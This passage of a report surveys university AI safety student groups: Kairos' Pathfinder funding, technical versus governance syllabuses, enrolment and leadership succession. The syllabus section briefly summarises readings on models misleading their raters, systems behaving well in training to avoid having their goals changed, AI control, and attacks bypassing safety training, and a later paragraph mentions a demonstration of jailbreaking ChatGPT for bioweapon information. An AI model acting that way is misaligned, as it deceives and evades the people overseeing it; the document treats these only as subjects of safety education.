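Central support can spread useful knowledge quickly. A founder in Santiago or Hanoi can now learn how a reading group works without knowing someone at Harvard, and Pathfinder can share the cost of guides, workshops and financial administration among 100 universities. Kairos says it aims to support decentralised community building, and it doesn't limit Pathfinder to one kind of AI safety group. Fellows still choose their own speakers and write their budgets.

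They do so with advice from a fairly small set of people, though. In late 2025 Kairos especially wanted senior mentors, who usually advise four or more organisers each. Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder* describes them as having "an outsized influence on the program". At four each, 25 senior mentors could cover 100 fellows. Applicants also had to say what they thought a group's main priorities should be. Kairos needs some way to reject poor mentors, but this question could also favour people who already agree with its staff. Mentors who have run successful groups will naturally recommend what worked for them, and many of those groups had copied Harvard or Stanford.

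Nobody has measured whether groups have become more alike since Pathfinder began. Some similarity would exist anyway, because organisers were already borrowing one another's methods without a central programme. Kairos could learn a lot by encouraging its mentors to try different methods at comparable groups, such as homework at some and reading in meetings at others. Unlike any single university, it has enough groups for a useful comparison.

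Kairos may also gain influence over members' careers. On its support grant form, it asks applicants for permission to share their data with organisations that are recruiting, and promises that refusing won't affect the application. It is now building Talent Commons, a database it hopes AI safety organisations will use to find candidates. People will be able to see their own profiles and opt out. The database could help employers notice a good organiser at an obscure university. But a student who relies on Kairos for a group's budget, a mentor and introductions to employers may hesitate to criticise it, whatever its staff intend.

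#### Doubts about rapid growth

Readers mostly welcomed the $50 million announcement, but one warned Kairos against taking on too much at once. Kairos was starting an incubator, a special projects team and a talent database while enlarging its older programmes, and the reader doubted it would be easy to tell which of these were succeeding. An organisation that grows from three people to 18 in a year can also end up with staff it doesn't know how to manage. For student groups, the most immediate risk is probably slower replies from a distracted team, though the new groups team should help.

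Another reader questioned whether training more safety researchers would reduce the danger. If AI companies need nine researchers who make systems more capable for every one who makes them safer, a shortage of safety researchers may be what holds the companies back, because they pay well enough to fill the other nine jobs easily. Training more could then speed up AI development. The reader wanted a serious effort to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse.

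A student organiser replied that Kairos screens applicants for genuine concern about AI, teaches them to question whether a job at an AI company would help, and supports policy work. The organiser thought even a programme that accidentally trained one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would be worthwhile, because far fewer people work on safety. The organiser runs a project that advises groups before they join Pathfinder, and so has reason to think well of Kairos.

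The two disagree mainly about what safety research does inside a company. The organiser is right that adding a safety researcher is valuable even at that exchange rate if the research mostly exposes dangers that would otherwise go unnoticed, but the critic's objection has merit if it mostly makes products reliable enough to sell. Companies do both kinds of work, so the answer depends on which jobs the students take. The critic found Kairos's programmes outside technical research easier to support, but didn't know how much of the $50 million would go to them.

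If Coefficient Giving withdrew its support, the effects would be uneven. Weekly discussions cost little if a university provides the room, and organisers in Vancouver and Berlin started groups with uncertain funding or none. Offices, retreats, paid staff and free dinners would be much harder to keep. The largest groups would have the most to lose, but they have alumni in well-paid jobs and names that other donors recognise. A two-year-old group at a small university would have neither, and might lose its mentor and its funding at about the same time.

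## Technical and governance work in syllabuses and enrolments

Most AI safety student groups started with technical courses, and many now run a governance course as well. The technical course is usually still larger. At Georgia Tech, whose organisers have published the fullest figures, the technical course had about three times as many places as the governance course in 2025–26. A group's emphasis seems to depend mostly on what students at its university study, and less on its founders' degrees or its funders.

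### The spread of governance courses

In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups enrolled about 130 people in 13 technical sections and 15 people in two governance reading groups, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. The organisers had recruited mainly among mathematics and computer science students, so the imbalance is weak evidence of how many students would have preferred governance.

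By summer 2024 Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) was offering a technical and a policy fellowship, each eight weeks long (*2024 Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowship and Socials in Boston*, 2024). AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* reports over 100 past applicants, about half of whom were accepted. The group gives almost the same figures for its technical fellowship. If both are right, governance's share of places rose from about a tenth in 2022 to about half. But the two announcements share much of their wording, and the technical one lists no rounds after autumn 2023, so the policy figure may be old or copied.

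Other American groups borrowed from Harvard's policy course. *Policy Fellowship*, the spring 2026 invitation from the Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC), repeats word for word the four discussion questions that Harvard's AISST had used a year earlier. Columbia's technical and governance fellowships both began on 22 September 2025, according to CAIAC's *News* (2025). At Berkeley that autumn, BASIS took its first week of policy readings unchanged from an older Harvard syllabus, although Harvard's organisers had since replaced one of those readings. BASIS changed more in the second week and added an opening meeting on the difference between AI safety and AI security.

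In Britain, Oxford's first group set out in 2022 to bring more technical people into AI safety research. By 2024 the university's AI society had a Safety and Governance team, which became the independent Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). OAISI supports both technical and governance work because it regards AI safety as a "sociotechnical issue" (OAISI, *About*). In early 2025 it offered a fellowship with a choice of technical or governance track in the second half, which provisionally replaced a course on strategy. Nottingham's group, NAISI, also teaches both subjects.

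Groningen's organisers split their course into technical and governance versions for 2024–25, after more than 40 students had taken a general course over two years. AISIG's *Courses* explains that most of the students had either a technical or a legal background. Both versions covered the same core topics, but the technical one had extra sessions on subjects such as interpretability, while the governance one spent more time on case studies. Students could choose the version further from their own degree.

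Smaller European groups could offer a governance course without designing their own. AI Safety Gothenburg's *AI Safety Courses* advertised shared alignment and governance courses that more than 20 groups were hosting, apparently in spring 2024. AI Safety Collab (2025), the shared course run by the European network ENAIS, offered a similar choice in summer 2025. Its shorter winter round had a single curriculum for everyone, so the number of governance courses can also fall.

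ML4Good began in France as a programming bootcamp and now gives technical work and governance equal weight. ML4Good (2026) announced two technical camps and two governance and strategy camps in Europe for September and October, each with about 20 places. The governance and strategy camps are also for people going into operations, media or field-building, so only some of their participants will work on governance.

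Several groups still teach mainly one subject. AI Safety UCI, at Irvine, designed its spring 2026 course for people considering technical research. In Lausanne, 16 people attended the *AI Safety Fellowship*, four evenings on alignment for students who knew the basics of machine learning. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the eight-week summer course at MIT, has one week on governance. In Washington, the groups at Georgetown and George Washington University run only policy programmes.

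| University | Technical course | Governance course | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Yes | Yes | Over 100 applicants for each, about half accepted |
| MIT | Yes | One week of eight | None for summer 2026 |
| Columbia | Yes | Yes | Ten facilitators across both, spring 2025 |
| Berkeley | Student-taught class by 2023 | Autumn 2025 | None for the policy course |
| Georgia Tech | Yes | Yes | About 126 technical and 43 policy places, 2025–26 |
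| Northwestern | General course, spring 2025 | Winter 2026 | None |
| UC Irvine | Spring 2026 | None listed | None |
| Georgetown | None listed | Yes, but paused in autumn 2025 | None |
| George Washington | None | Spring 2026 | 12 started, 5 finished |
| Oxford | Track in a shared course, early 2025 | Track in the same course | Groups of five to eight |
| Nottingham | Yes | Spring 2026 | None |
| Groningen | 2024–25 | 2024–25 | Over 40 people in the two years before the split |
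| Lausanne | Spring 2026 | None listed | 16 attended |

Eight of the 13 groups have taught both technical safety and governance. All 13 describe their courses publicly in some detail, though, and a group with one overworked organiser is less likely to do that or to run two courses.

### Enrolment and attendance

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative received 94 applications for its policy fellowship in autumn 2025 and accepted about 22 people. Its technical fellowship received 150 applications. The policy fellowship could have been much larger if the organisers had been able to run more groups and enough of the applicants were suitable. In spring 2026, 27 people applied for the policy fellowship and 21 got in. Non-students account for about half of the drop in applications, as 38 applied in the autumn and three in the spring.

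Policy fellows were much more likely to stay than technical fellows. Georgia Tech's policy groups finished at about 85% of their starting size, compared with about 50% for its technical groups. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT governance groups kept 14 of 15 participants, while the technical course kept fewer than half. Meeting in person doesn't explain the policy groups' higher retention at Georgia Tech, because most of its autumn policy fellows met online, where the organisers find it harder to keep people engaged.

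The policy courses may have kept more people because their readings are easier to follow without mathematics. Georgia Tech also accepted a smaller share of policy applicants in the autumn, so those it accepted may have been keener. The organisers think discussion works best with five or six people, so to allow for dropouts they recommend starting with six to eight in a policy group and ten to twelve in a technical one.

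Experience at George Washington University suggests that workload matters more than subject. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* reports that 12 students joined the AI Policy Accelerator's writing fellowship in spring 2026 and five finished. They had eight weekly workshops and were supposed to research and write a policy memo between them. Many missed workshops or arrived without doing the work. The founder now thinks a reading group would be a better use of everyone's time.

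### A technical and a governance syllabus

*Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), an unsigned technical syllabus, covers much the same subjects as the courses at MIT and Columbia. The Brown AI Safety Team's draft syllabus for its spring 2026 policy course (BAIST, 2026) covers very different subjects.

| Session | Technical syllabus | Brown's governance syllabus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Machine learning (optional) | Foundations |
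| 1 | Faulty rewards and deception | Frameworks for governing AI |
| 2 | Unintended goals | Audits and evaluations |
| 3 | AI progress and risk scenarios | Control of computing power |
| 4 | Interpretability | US policy |
| 5 | AI control | EU and Chinese policy |
| 6 | Oversight of highly capable systems | The Middle East and North Africa |
| 7 | Red teaming | Guest topic |
| 8 | Policy, evaluations and careers | Current work in AI safety |

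The technical course begins with the two alignment problems, faulty rewards in week 1 and unintended goals in week 2. A week 1 paper found that training a language model on human ratings can make it better at misleading its raters. In week 2, students read that a sophisticated system with the wrong goal might behave well during training only to stop its developers from changing that goal. Week 3 covers forecasts and stories of how a catastrophe could happen.

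Most of the remaining weeks cover possible solutions. Students read three interpretability papers on finding the parts of a neural network that represent particular concepts, which is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several concepts. The next week is on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is deliberately working against its overseers. Students then study how people might supervise work too hard for them to check directly, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides. In the red-teaming week, they read about attacks that bypass models' safety training and about hidden bad behaviour that survives it.

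Governance takes up part of the last week, with a primer on safety standards and a list of tools available to regulators. Students can then spend up to four more weeks on a research project.

Harvard's policy fellowship begins with the same video on neural networks as the technical syllabus, but policy fellows watch only the first twelve and a half minutes. The optional preparation for the technical course takes about two and a half hours and covers how networks learn. The rest of the first week in the summer 2025 policy syllabus consists of readings on the importance of algorithms, data and computing power for national security, and on whether a shortage of chips or data will slow AI progress before 2030 (AISST, 2025).

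The second week of the policy fellowship covers risks including malicious use, loss of control, job losses and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. Both syllabuses include an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard, so policy fellows also read the central technical argument. In the third week they compare broad principles with detailed rules and read about the powers US agencies already have over AI. An earlier version from AISST continued with a week on audits, including a paper on testing models for extreme risks. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023) lists the same paper in BlueDot Impact's governance course.

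Policy readings can go out of date quickly. Harvard's summer 2025 syllabus still included an article on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked that January. By spring 2026, Harvard's organisers had replaced questions about audits and special hardware with ones about legal liability, competition with China, export controls, and whether to pause AI development or seek American dominance. *Week 7*, MAIA's governance session at MIT, covers several of the same subjects. Northwestern's course covers more unusual ones, such as AI-assisted coups, warfare and copyright.

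Technical syllabuses also change, but older papers often remain useful. A 2017 paper on learning from human preferences still explains a method that developers use, whereas a revoked order is mostly of historical interest. A group that borrows a governance syllabus therefore needs somebody who follows the news and can revise the readings every term.

#### Skills and likely jobs

The two courses prepare students for different work. CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* requires familiarity with neural networks and the main ways of training them. Students who finish it can take the *Advanced Technical Fellowship*, which requires fluent Python and about three hours of independent work a week. Columbia doesn't seem to have an advanced policy course. Its introductory policy course requires no policy experience and mostly gives students practice in reading and debating proposals.

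Technical students might go on to research or engineering jobs on the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* lists as common destinations. Its *Frontier AI Governance* lists alumni employers that include the European Commission, NATO and the think tank RAND, but also the same three AI companies and technical research organisations such as Redwood Research. Some of these alumni may have had their jobs before taking the course, so the list is better evidence of who studies governance than of what the course leads to.

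### Work outside the listed courses

A group that teaches only a technical course may still do governance work. Georgia Tech's group taught one course in 2024–25, a technical one, but in February 2025 its organisers showed congressional staff how to get ChatGPT to produce information about biological weapons and reveal private medical data. Yixiong and Parv also describe how about 12 members spent three weeks writing responses to two federal consultations on AI. The responses gave the group its first chance to involve public policy students and staff directly, and led to a permanent governance working group.

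A course title is also a poor guide to how much attention students give to catastrophic risks. At George Washington, most of the memos dealt with subjects such as deepfakes, mental health chatbots and the use of AI to speed up economic growth. One of the two memos the founder thought best was about AI and rent prices in San Francisco. The founder later wished members had at least learned the arguments about catastrophe.

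Enrolment figures are a poor measure of what members do, because most fellows at Georgia Tech don't stay involved and some of the most active members spend their time running the group. To find out, a group would have to ask members about their projects and how they spend their time.

### Why groups differ

Founders' degrees only partly explain whether a group teaches technical or governance material. The founder at George Washington had just completed a mathematics degree but felt more comfortable in policy. Gaurav Sett founded the Georgia Tech group, which taught mainly technical material for years. Georgia Tech reported in April 2026 that he was doing a PhD in public policy at RAND's graduate school. Computer science students run many groups, including Georgia Tech's and, when Delta's *Humans of TU Delft* interviewed Jan Wehner, the one at Delft. That may help explain why so many groups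 began with a technical course.

Mentor availability seems to affect a group's size more than what it teaches. Georgia Tech's organisers long struggled to find professors interested in AI safety, but they still taught technical material. At Northwestern, AI Safety & Governance's *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship* (2026) says that a shortage of experienced facilitators kept the group from accepting more people. The group started the course despite the shortage, less than a year after the general course described in *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025), which was based on BlueDot's material.

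Washington is a good place to test whether nearby governments and employers influence a group's focus on technical or governance work. George Washington University's campus is three blocks from the White House. In one semester the AI Policy Accelerator, a student group there, held three talks by guests from policy organisations and helped organise a policy conference for 35 students. The university also has a technical AI safety laboratory for graduate students, so the group could have found technical mentors if its founder had wanted them.

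The Georgetown AI Association in Washington runs an eight-week policy fellowship, though it didn't offer one in autumn 2025. The group says its members have worked at the State Department, the Treasury, the Senate and the White House. Some of these members are alumni, who may have found the jobs without the group's help.

Both universities attract students who already want careers in government, so one can't separate the effect of the city from that of the student body by looking at Washington alone. Berlin is a better comparison. At the Hertie School, which teaches public policy, 27 people attended a careers talk in April 2026. The invitation, Hertie AI Policy Initiative's *AI Safety Careers & Policy Fellowships*, described AI safety as "how to regulate AI to prevent risks". The Hertie group had also helped hold an evening on putting European AI rules into practice, according to CIVICA's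 *AI Policy x Innovation* (2026). Elsewhere in Berlin, the BLISS reading group held a series on technical alignment.

Imperial College London is close to Parliament, but its students are mostly scientists and engineers, and its early AI safety activity was a technical paper discussion. Being close to government probably helps an existing policy group find speakers and internships, but whether anyone starts one seems to depend more on the students. Groningen's organisers gave the same explanation for their two courses.

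There is little sign that funders push groups towards technical or governance work. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship accepts both technical and policy groups. It paid for most of the George Washington programme and gave the founder a mentor from a policy think tank. Funders may still influence groups more subtly, for example through their choice of mentors, but a new organiser can evidently get money for a group that teaches no technical material.

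### Whether to add a governance track

In late 2022 the University of Southern California (USC) organiser who sought advice from Harvard and MIT on research projects also asked how valuable their governance track was. The organiser thought governance was important and didn't want the whole field to be technical, but all the group's members were better at technical subjects than at philosophy, politics or economics. The organiser was unsure whether to recruit a different kind of student or put that effort into the existing members.

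The Harvard and MIT organiser who replied wrote mostly about research projects and the introductory course, but shared the common worry about teaching machine learning to students who don't care about safety. A governance course carries less of this risk because it teaches hardly any machine learning. It may attract people who just want a good policy job, but they are unlikely to speed up AI research.

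A small group has good reasons to specialise. A second course requires more facilitators, publicity and rooms, and an organiser who knows only one of the subjects may teach the other badly. The founder at George Washington doubted that most members could explain what a transformer or a graphics processing unit is, and felt unqualified to teach them. Students also lose little if a nearby group teaches the other subject. MIT's organisers can concentrate on technical material because students who want a policy course can take Harvard's.

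The same example shows the danger of separating the subjects completely. The founder warned that people in AI policy soon notice when someone doesn't understand the technology and stop taking that person seriously. Technical students can know too little about governance. Harvard's technical fellowship leaves out the governance implications of the problems it covers, though students can take both courses. A researcher who develops a test for dangerous abilities will do more good if they know which regulator or company might use it and what would happen if a model failed it.

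Offering a governance course alongside a technical one also brings in people whom the technical course would miss. Harvard's policy fellows have included students from its law, business and government schools. At Georgia Tech, public policy students had little to do with the group until it answered the federal consultations. Because so many syllabuses are available to copy, the main difficulty in running a governance course is finding someone who can lead the discussions and keep the readings current.

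USC's organisers later combined the subjects. Their undated AI Safety USC curriculum covers alignment and governance in one course, taught in groups of five to ten. They warn that people who know one subject well may find the other less interesting. Oxford's format reduces that problem by splitting the group after three weeks, but it requires enough students and facilitators for two tracks. A new group with one or two organisers would probably do best to start with a combined course like USC's and add a separate governance track once enough students ask for it and someone is ready to teach it.

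## Which groups outlasted their founders

A student group has outlasted its founders if it still runs programmes and the people running them didn't start it. A website or directory entry is not enough, because either can stay up long after the last meeting. Of the 13 groups below, all of which seem to date from around 2022 or 2023, three clearly pass and four probably do. Two have lapsed or seem to have lapsed. For the other four, it is unclear who is in charge or whether the founders have left.

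| Group | Founded | Evidence of a handover | Known gap | Latest sign of activity | Outlasted its founders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | 2022 | Two later students are co-directors | None | Fellowships, spring 2026 | Yes |
| Harvard | Spring 2022 | A member became director after earlier leaders graduated | None | Two fellowships, spring 2026 | Yes |
| Oxford | January 2022, again in summer 2024 | Two presidents who founded neither group | None, but a new organisation in 2024 | Bootcamp planned for June 2026 | Yes |
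| Cambridge | September 2022 | Only full-time organiser left in 2023, co-directors by 2025 | None | Research programme, summer 2026 | Probably |
| MIT | Autumn 2022 | Founders' names unclear | None | Fellowship, autumn 2026 | Probably |
| Berkeley | By autumn 2022 | Founders' names unclear | None | National hackathon, early 2026 | Probably |
| Zurich | By 2022 | Founders' names unclear | None | Conference planned for November 2026 | Probably |
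| Stanford | Spring 2022 | None found | Unclear | "Active" in a directory, spring 2026 | Unclear |
| Yale (policy) | 2023 | None found | None | Over 40 fellows, autumn 2025 | Unclear |
| Groningen | By about 2023 | None found | None | "Very active" in a directory, spring 2026 | Unclear |
| Lausanne | By February 2023 | None found | Unclear | A course in spring 2026, perhaps by the same group | Unclear |
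| Penn | About 2023 | None before it lapsed | Late 2024 to August 2026 | Restart under way, August 2026 | No |
| USC | Autumn 2022 | None found | Unclear | On a list of universities without a group, July 2026 | Probably not |

The change of leadership is easiest to check at Georgia Tech. The group's co-directors in April 2026 were Yixiong Hao, a third-year student, and Rocio Perales Valdes, a second-year, according to the university. They would normally have arrived in 2023 and 2024, after Gaurav Sett founded the group. At Oxford, Rohan Selva-Radov, the president in 2024–25, was then a second-year undergraduate and so was probably still at school when the first Oxford group began.

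The best evidence that the MIT, Berkeley and Zurich groups outlasted their founders is the time that has passed. Anyone who founded a group as an undergraduate in 2022 would normally have graduated by summer 2026. MAIA, the MIT group, ran an introductory course that summer and advertised another for the autumn. But a founder who was a PhD student could still be at the university, and PhD students were prominent in the early Boston groups.

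Activity ratings alone can't settle the unclear cases. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a spring 2026 copy of the AISafety.com directory, rates Groningen's group "very active" and Stanford's "active", but doesn't name their leaders. A rating is more useful when a leader is known to have left. Jeremy Kintana used to direct the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative and now works at Kairos, and the directory still rates the Wisconsin group "very active". The table omits the Wisconsin group because its founding date is unclear.

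For most groups in the table, the latest sign of activity dates from before September 2026, so a group that failed to find successors last spring could still appear to have survived.

### Penn's lapse and restart

The group at the University of Pennsylvania produced more research than most student clubs. SafeAI@Penn's *The hub for AI safety at the University of Pennsylvania* lists ten news items from February 2023 to December 2024, and five are papers accepted by major conferences. OpenAI cited another paper, on representation engineering, on a grant scheme's web page. Programmers also added a technique from that paper to llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models.

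On 22 November 2024 the group hosted a talk by Leonard Tang, co-founder of the AI testing company Haize Labs. According to the last entry, dated 30 December, Alexander Chen, a second-year student and organiser, was joining the technical staff of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

One departure may not have ended the group by itself, since other organisers may also have graduated or become too busy. But much of the published work came from a few people. Richard Ren's name is on three of the ten entries and Bruce Lee's is on two. The group held weekly paper discussions that anyone could attend, but no introductory course appears in any of the entries. A course brings in beginners every term, some of whom can later take over. Papers build a group's reputation, but the group still needs someone to recruit and train new organisers.

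Safe AI @ Penn's web pages stayed online after its activities ended. In November 2025, almost a year after the last entry, its page in the university's club register still carried an invitation to new members. The page listed the group's size as 20 to 50 members but showed none as registered. The group's *Penn AI Newsletter* was still online in August 2026.

Meanwhile, interest in AI at Penn was growing. Hazem, one of the students restarting the group, points to a new AI centre, an AI degree and an annual AI Month. A separate centre for trustworthy AI ran a reading group on AI safety in summer 2026, mostly for non-undergraduates, and the EA chapter was active. Hazem was trying to recruit organisers and had reason to make Penn sound promising. Even so, it seems unlikely that the group lapsed because too few students were interested. It more likely ran out of people willing to run it.

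Hazem and Rhone announced the restart on 5 August 2026, shortly before beginning their second year. They would have arrived at Penn in autumn 2025, well after the old group's last recorded event. They had two mentors and a place in Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, and they credited the AI Safety Seeding Initiative with pushing them to begin. But they were still regaining access to the old group's email, Slack workspace, club page and data. Without these, they would have trouble contacting former members or learning which activities had worked.

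The gap lasted about 20 months and covered three full semesters. It is too early to call the restart a recovery, because it's unclear whether the new organisers ran a fellowship in autumn 2026. Penn was lucky to get two organisers, since Hazem had also looked for students to start EA groups at four nearby colleges and found none.

### What happened at USC

The University of Southern California (USC) group is harder to trace. It began in autumn 2022, and one of its organisers was already planning changes for the next term. The AISafety.com directory labelled it "semi-active" in March 2026. In July 2026, Chin and Rodskog listed USC among strong universities without a group.

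The group may have closed between March and July. It may also have stopped years earlier and stayed in the directory, or a few students may still meet without Chin and Rodskog knowing. An earlier closure is the most likely, because Penn's group was also "semi-active" in the directory in March and missing in July, and it had been dormant since late 2024.

Two other student clubs at USC work on related subjects, but neither appears to be a successor. CAIS++'s *Using Artificial Intelligence to Benefit Society at Large* describes teams of students who apply AI to social problems. The club took applications for autumn 2025. Shift SC's *AI Ethics at ShiftSC* describes workshops, research and public outreach on the ethics of AI. Shift SC calls itself the university's only student-run organisation for humane and ethical technology. This is weak evidence that no AI safety group was actively recruiting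 on campus, since Shift SC's members may regard safety as a different subject.

It is also unclear why the group apparently closed. It had no experienced research mentors in 2022, so members who wanted to do research may have gone elsewhere. But a lack of mentors doesn't usually seem to cause a group to close. Yixiong and Parv describe the same shortage at Georgia Tech, where the group has since changed leaders and grown.

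### Harvard's change of director

Gabe, who succeeded the founders of Harvard's AI safety group, had been involved since before it formally existed. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving tells his story in a post about the value of training and recruiting people for AI safety, using an AI-written summary of his own account. In his first year, Gabe received a copy of *The Precipice*. There was no AI safety group yet, but seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall to discuss threats to humanity's survival, and he joined them.

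Gabe then attended a long workshop in California and a winter interpretability bootcamp at Redwood Research. He met researchers in Berkeley through the bootcamp and applied for an internship at Redwood the next summer. He became the group's director after other members graduated. The summary gives no dates, but the bootcamp took place around the start of 2023, so he probably took over later that year or in 2024.

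Gabe has since joined OpenAI. By spring 2026, the group was running separate technical and policy fellowships, and a student who had been at Harvard before it began would normally have graduated. Somebody must therefore have replaced him too, so the group has probably had at least three sets of leaders.

Gabe had several years of his degree left when the Harvard group started, so he had time to learn how it worked before leading it. Some of the early leaders had also founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which supports the group. Hazem and Rhone had to start by looking for the passwords, whereas a new director at Harvard could get help from people who knew the group's history.

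Harvard's early methods could easily have made the change of leadership harder. The group relied on experienced researchers to lead its reading groups, which probably improved the teaching but gave ordinary members little practice at running anything. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* also lists poor task management among that term's mistakes. Organisers sometimes didn't know who was doing what, which would have made it hard for a successor to take over their jobs.

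### Names, committees and communities

Whether Oxford's first group survived depends on what counts as the group. The name OxAI Safety Hub had disappeared by the time the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) formed in 2024 under its own founders. But some people stayed involved, including Louis Thomson, who went from a Labs project to OAISI's committee. AI safety activities at Oxford seem to have continued throughout, though a search for the original name alone would suggest that the group had died.

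OAISI's founders stopped leading it within about a year. OAISI's *Current members*, which seems to date from spring or summer 2025, lists Selva-Radov as president and co-founder Gracie Green as a previous member. The other co-founder, Nick Marsh, had become an adviser and was on leave from Oxford to work for the AI Futures Project, which had recently published *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress.

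The committee was large enough to absorb these departures. A later page from the Oxford AI Safety Initiative shows that four of the six people still had roles in February 2026. James Lester, who had helped run the introductory programmes, was now president, and Selva-Radov had become an adviser. This is probably the smoothest handover on record at any of the groups, because the new president had already done the work and the old one was still available to answer questions.

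At Penn, the group's name outlasted its committee. Harvard's group changed its name with no known break in its programmes. Counting groups by name would treat a change like this as one group closing and another starting, which would make student groups look less durable than they are.

SPAR and Oxford's Labs are programmes that now run outside the student groups that created them. Full-time students at Stanford also started MATS, according to Asya Bergal. Stanford's group may have stopped running courses, but thousands of people now apply to SPAR, which the group's early organisers helped to create.

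### Graduation and early departures

Organisers know years in advance when they will graduate, but many don't plan for succession until their last few months. Lucy and Josh, who founded the University of British Columbia (UBC) group, had to plan late because they started it in their final year. They write that finding successors was hard. Of the 32 people they accepted onto the introductory course in the first term, only one wanted to lead a discussion group in the second.

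They had more success with people who joined the team in other ways. Three people offered to help at the launch event, and two of them were core organisers by the end of the year. The leadership team grew from four to 12. In the second term Lucy went to London for a research fellowship, and the others put one person in charge of each programme. This worked well, and it let the team test whether it could manage without one founder while the other was still there. The founders then handed the group over. UBC's group started in 2024, too recently to be included in the table, and it hasn't been through many changes of leadership so far.

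Job offers are harder to plan for. Alexander Chen left Penn's group for xAI in the second year of a degree, and Marsh took leave from Oxford. Adam, who had joined Harvard's group through the reading course, met a Redwood Research leader at one of its retreats. He applied to MATS, then took time off from university to work at Redwood, where he has stayed. These groups exist mainly to help people like Adam into the field, but doing so takes away some of the members best able to lead them.

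*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advises organisers to protect their research time. It also recommends finding successors well in advance and gradually giving them more responsibility. Organisers can do both if they start early, but one who waits until a job offer arrives may have only a few weeks to prepare a successor.

The Georgia Tech group carried on after Parv Mahajan, who helped lead it, left for a job at METR, and by April 2026 it had an executive board of ten. Penn may also have had several organisers, so board size alone can't explain the different outcomes, but a group with ten leaders is much less likely to lose all of them in one year than a group with only a few.

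### Finding and training successors

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative draws almost all its organisers from former students of its six-week fellowship, which takes more than 70 students each semester and so gives the group many people to choose from. Ishan Khire attended one general meeting as a first-year student and then took the fellowship. In July 2026 he was the first-named of nine authors on the group's retrospective. UBC's experience suggests that a small group can't rely on its course alone for organisers, since its course had 32 places and produced one volunteer, who might have changed their mind.

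Personal invitations also matter. Mahajan became an organiser at Georgia Tech within about a week of having dinner with Hao. Another member, Andrew, joined through a friendship with Hao and a one-to-one conversation with a different organiser. These are the group's own favourite examples, and nobody has counted how many similar conversations led nowhere. But an hour over dinner is little time compared with what a good organiser later gives.

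Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative also tests new organisers with a two-week trial. Experienced organisers watch how quickly candidates reply and finish tasks, whether they work well with the team, and whether they care enough to put in the hours. The group thinks this reveals things that applications and interviews rarely do, but it hasn't published how the people it chose performed later. A more certain benefit is that newcomers learn to handle finances and fellowship logistics before the people who normally do these jobs leave.

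Personality may matter as much as training. Hao told the university that a student could do little directly about AI safety in the next three to five years, and would achieve more by persuading other capable people to work on it. An organiser who believes this has more reason to stay when offered a research job than one who sees the group mainly as a route to such a job.

### Staff, offices and passwords

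The groups at Harvard, MIT, Oxford and Cambridge all have paid staff or support from an organisation that employs them, and all four were still running programmes in 2026. Staff can remember what happened three years ago and keep a course going during exams. But funders tend to pay for staff at groups that are already doing well, so the support may partly be a result of their success. Paid staff are not essential, since Georgia Tech's group is entirely student-run, with a few faculty advisers, and Zurich's had only volunteers in early 2026.

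The evidence that offices help groups outlast their founders is weaker. Harvard's office may have made it easier to find future leaders, but MIT's group started without one and is still running. Georgia Tech's group got a dedicated room for coworking and fellowships only in 2025–26, after it had changed leaders. The room is free, so even a group with little money can ask a friendly department for one.

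Organisers agree more about written records. *The Short Timelines Strategy* recommends documents that cover each role, the group's passwords and property, and what has succeeded or failed. Lucy and Josh want every team member to write instructions for their own job before the year ends. Nobody has compared groups that do this with groups that don't, but the difficulties at Penn are direct evidence of what can go wrong. It's unclear, though, whether Penn's old organisers left good notes in accounts that their successors couldn't open.

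A group could avoid this problem by using a shared email address and giving at least two people full control of every account. Official registration may also help, because a university office can transfer a club page after its owners leave. An unregistered group like UBC's would have no club page for the university to transfer if all its organisers left at once.

### Groups that leave no record

Groups that close rarely publish retrospectives. Their last organisers have usually graduated or started a job, and they have no successors to advise. The accounts from Georgia Tech, UBC, Harvard and MIT all come from people whose groups were still running and had plans for the next term. Their advice may be good, but some groups that closed may have followed it too. At Penn, for example, organisers invited well-known speakers and members published at leading conferences.

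The table has a similar bias because it includes only groups with a public record. Penn's lapse is well documented mainly because two students decided to restart the group. USC's group is in the table partly because one of its organisers asked for advice in public in 2022. A group that ran a single reading course in 2023 and then stopped may have left no public record. The survival rate in the table is therefore almost certainly higher than the rate among all groups founded in those years.

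The best way to measure survival would be to find out what happened to every group on an old list. Michael Chen's 2022 list would suit this well because Chen compiled it before anyone knew which groups would last. Most of its entries were EA chapters, though, so a researcher would have to decide whether a chapter that dropped its AI course but kept meeting had survived.

Kairos could produce better figures with less work because it receives applications from organisers every semester. If it published how many of the groups it has incubated still run a course two years later, and how many have new leaders, new founders would have a much better idea of their chances. The figures would also help show whether groups with mentors last longer, although some of any difference could come from how Kairos selects the groups it supports.

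### Whether closing is a failure

A group that closes when its founder graduates may still have been well worth running if it brought two or three people into AI safety. Asya Bergal argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on important work can almost double their own lifetime impact. This argument depends on the people the group recruited not having found the field anyway.

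Penn's old group arguably succeeded on these terms. Its members' papers are still available to other researchers, and at least one led to a tool that people use. Alexander Chen's move to xAI is harder to assess because the announcement doesn't describe the job, and technical staff at an AI company can work on making models safer, more capable or both.

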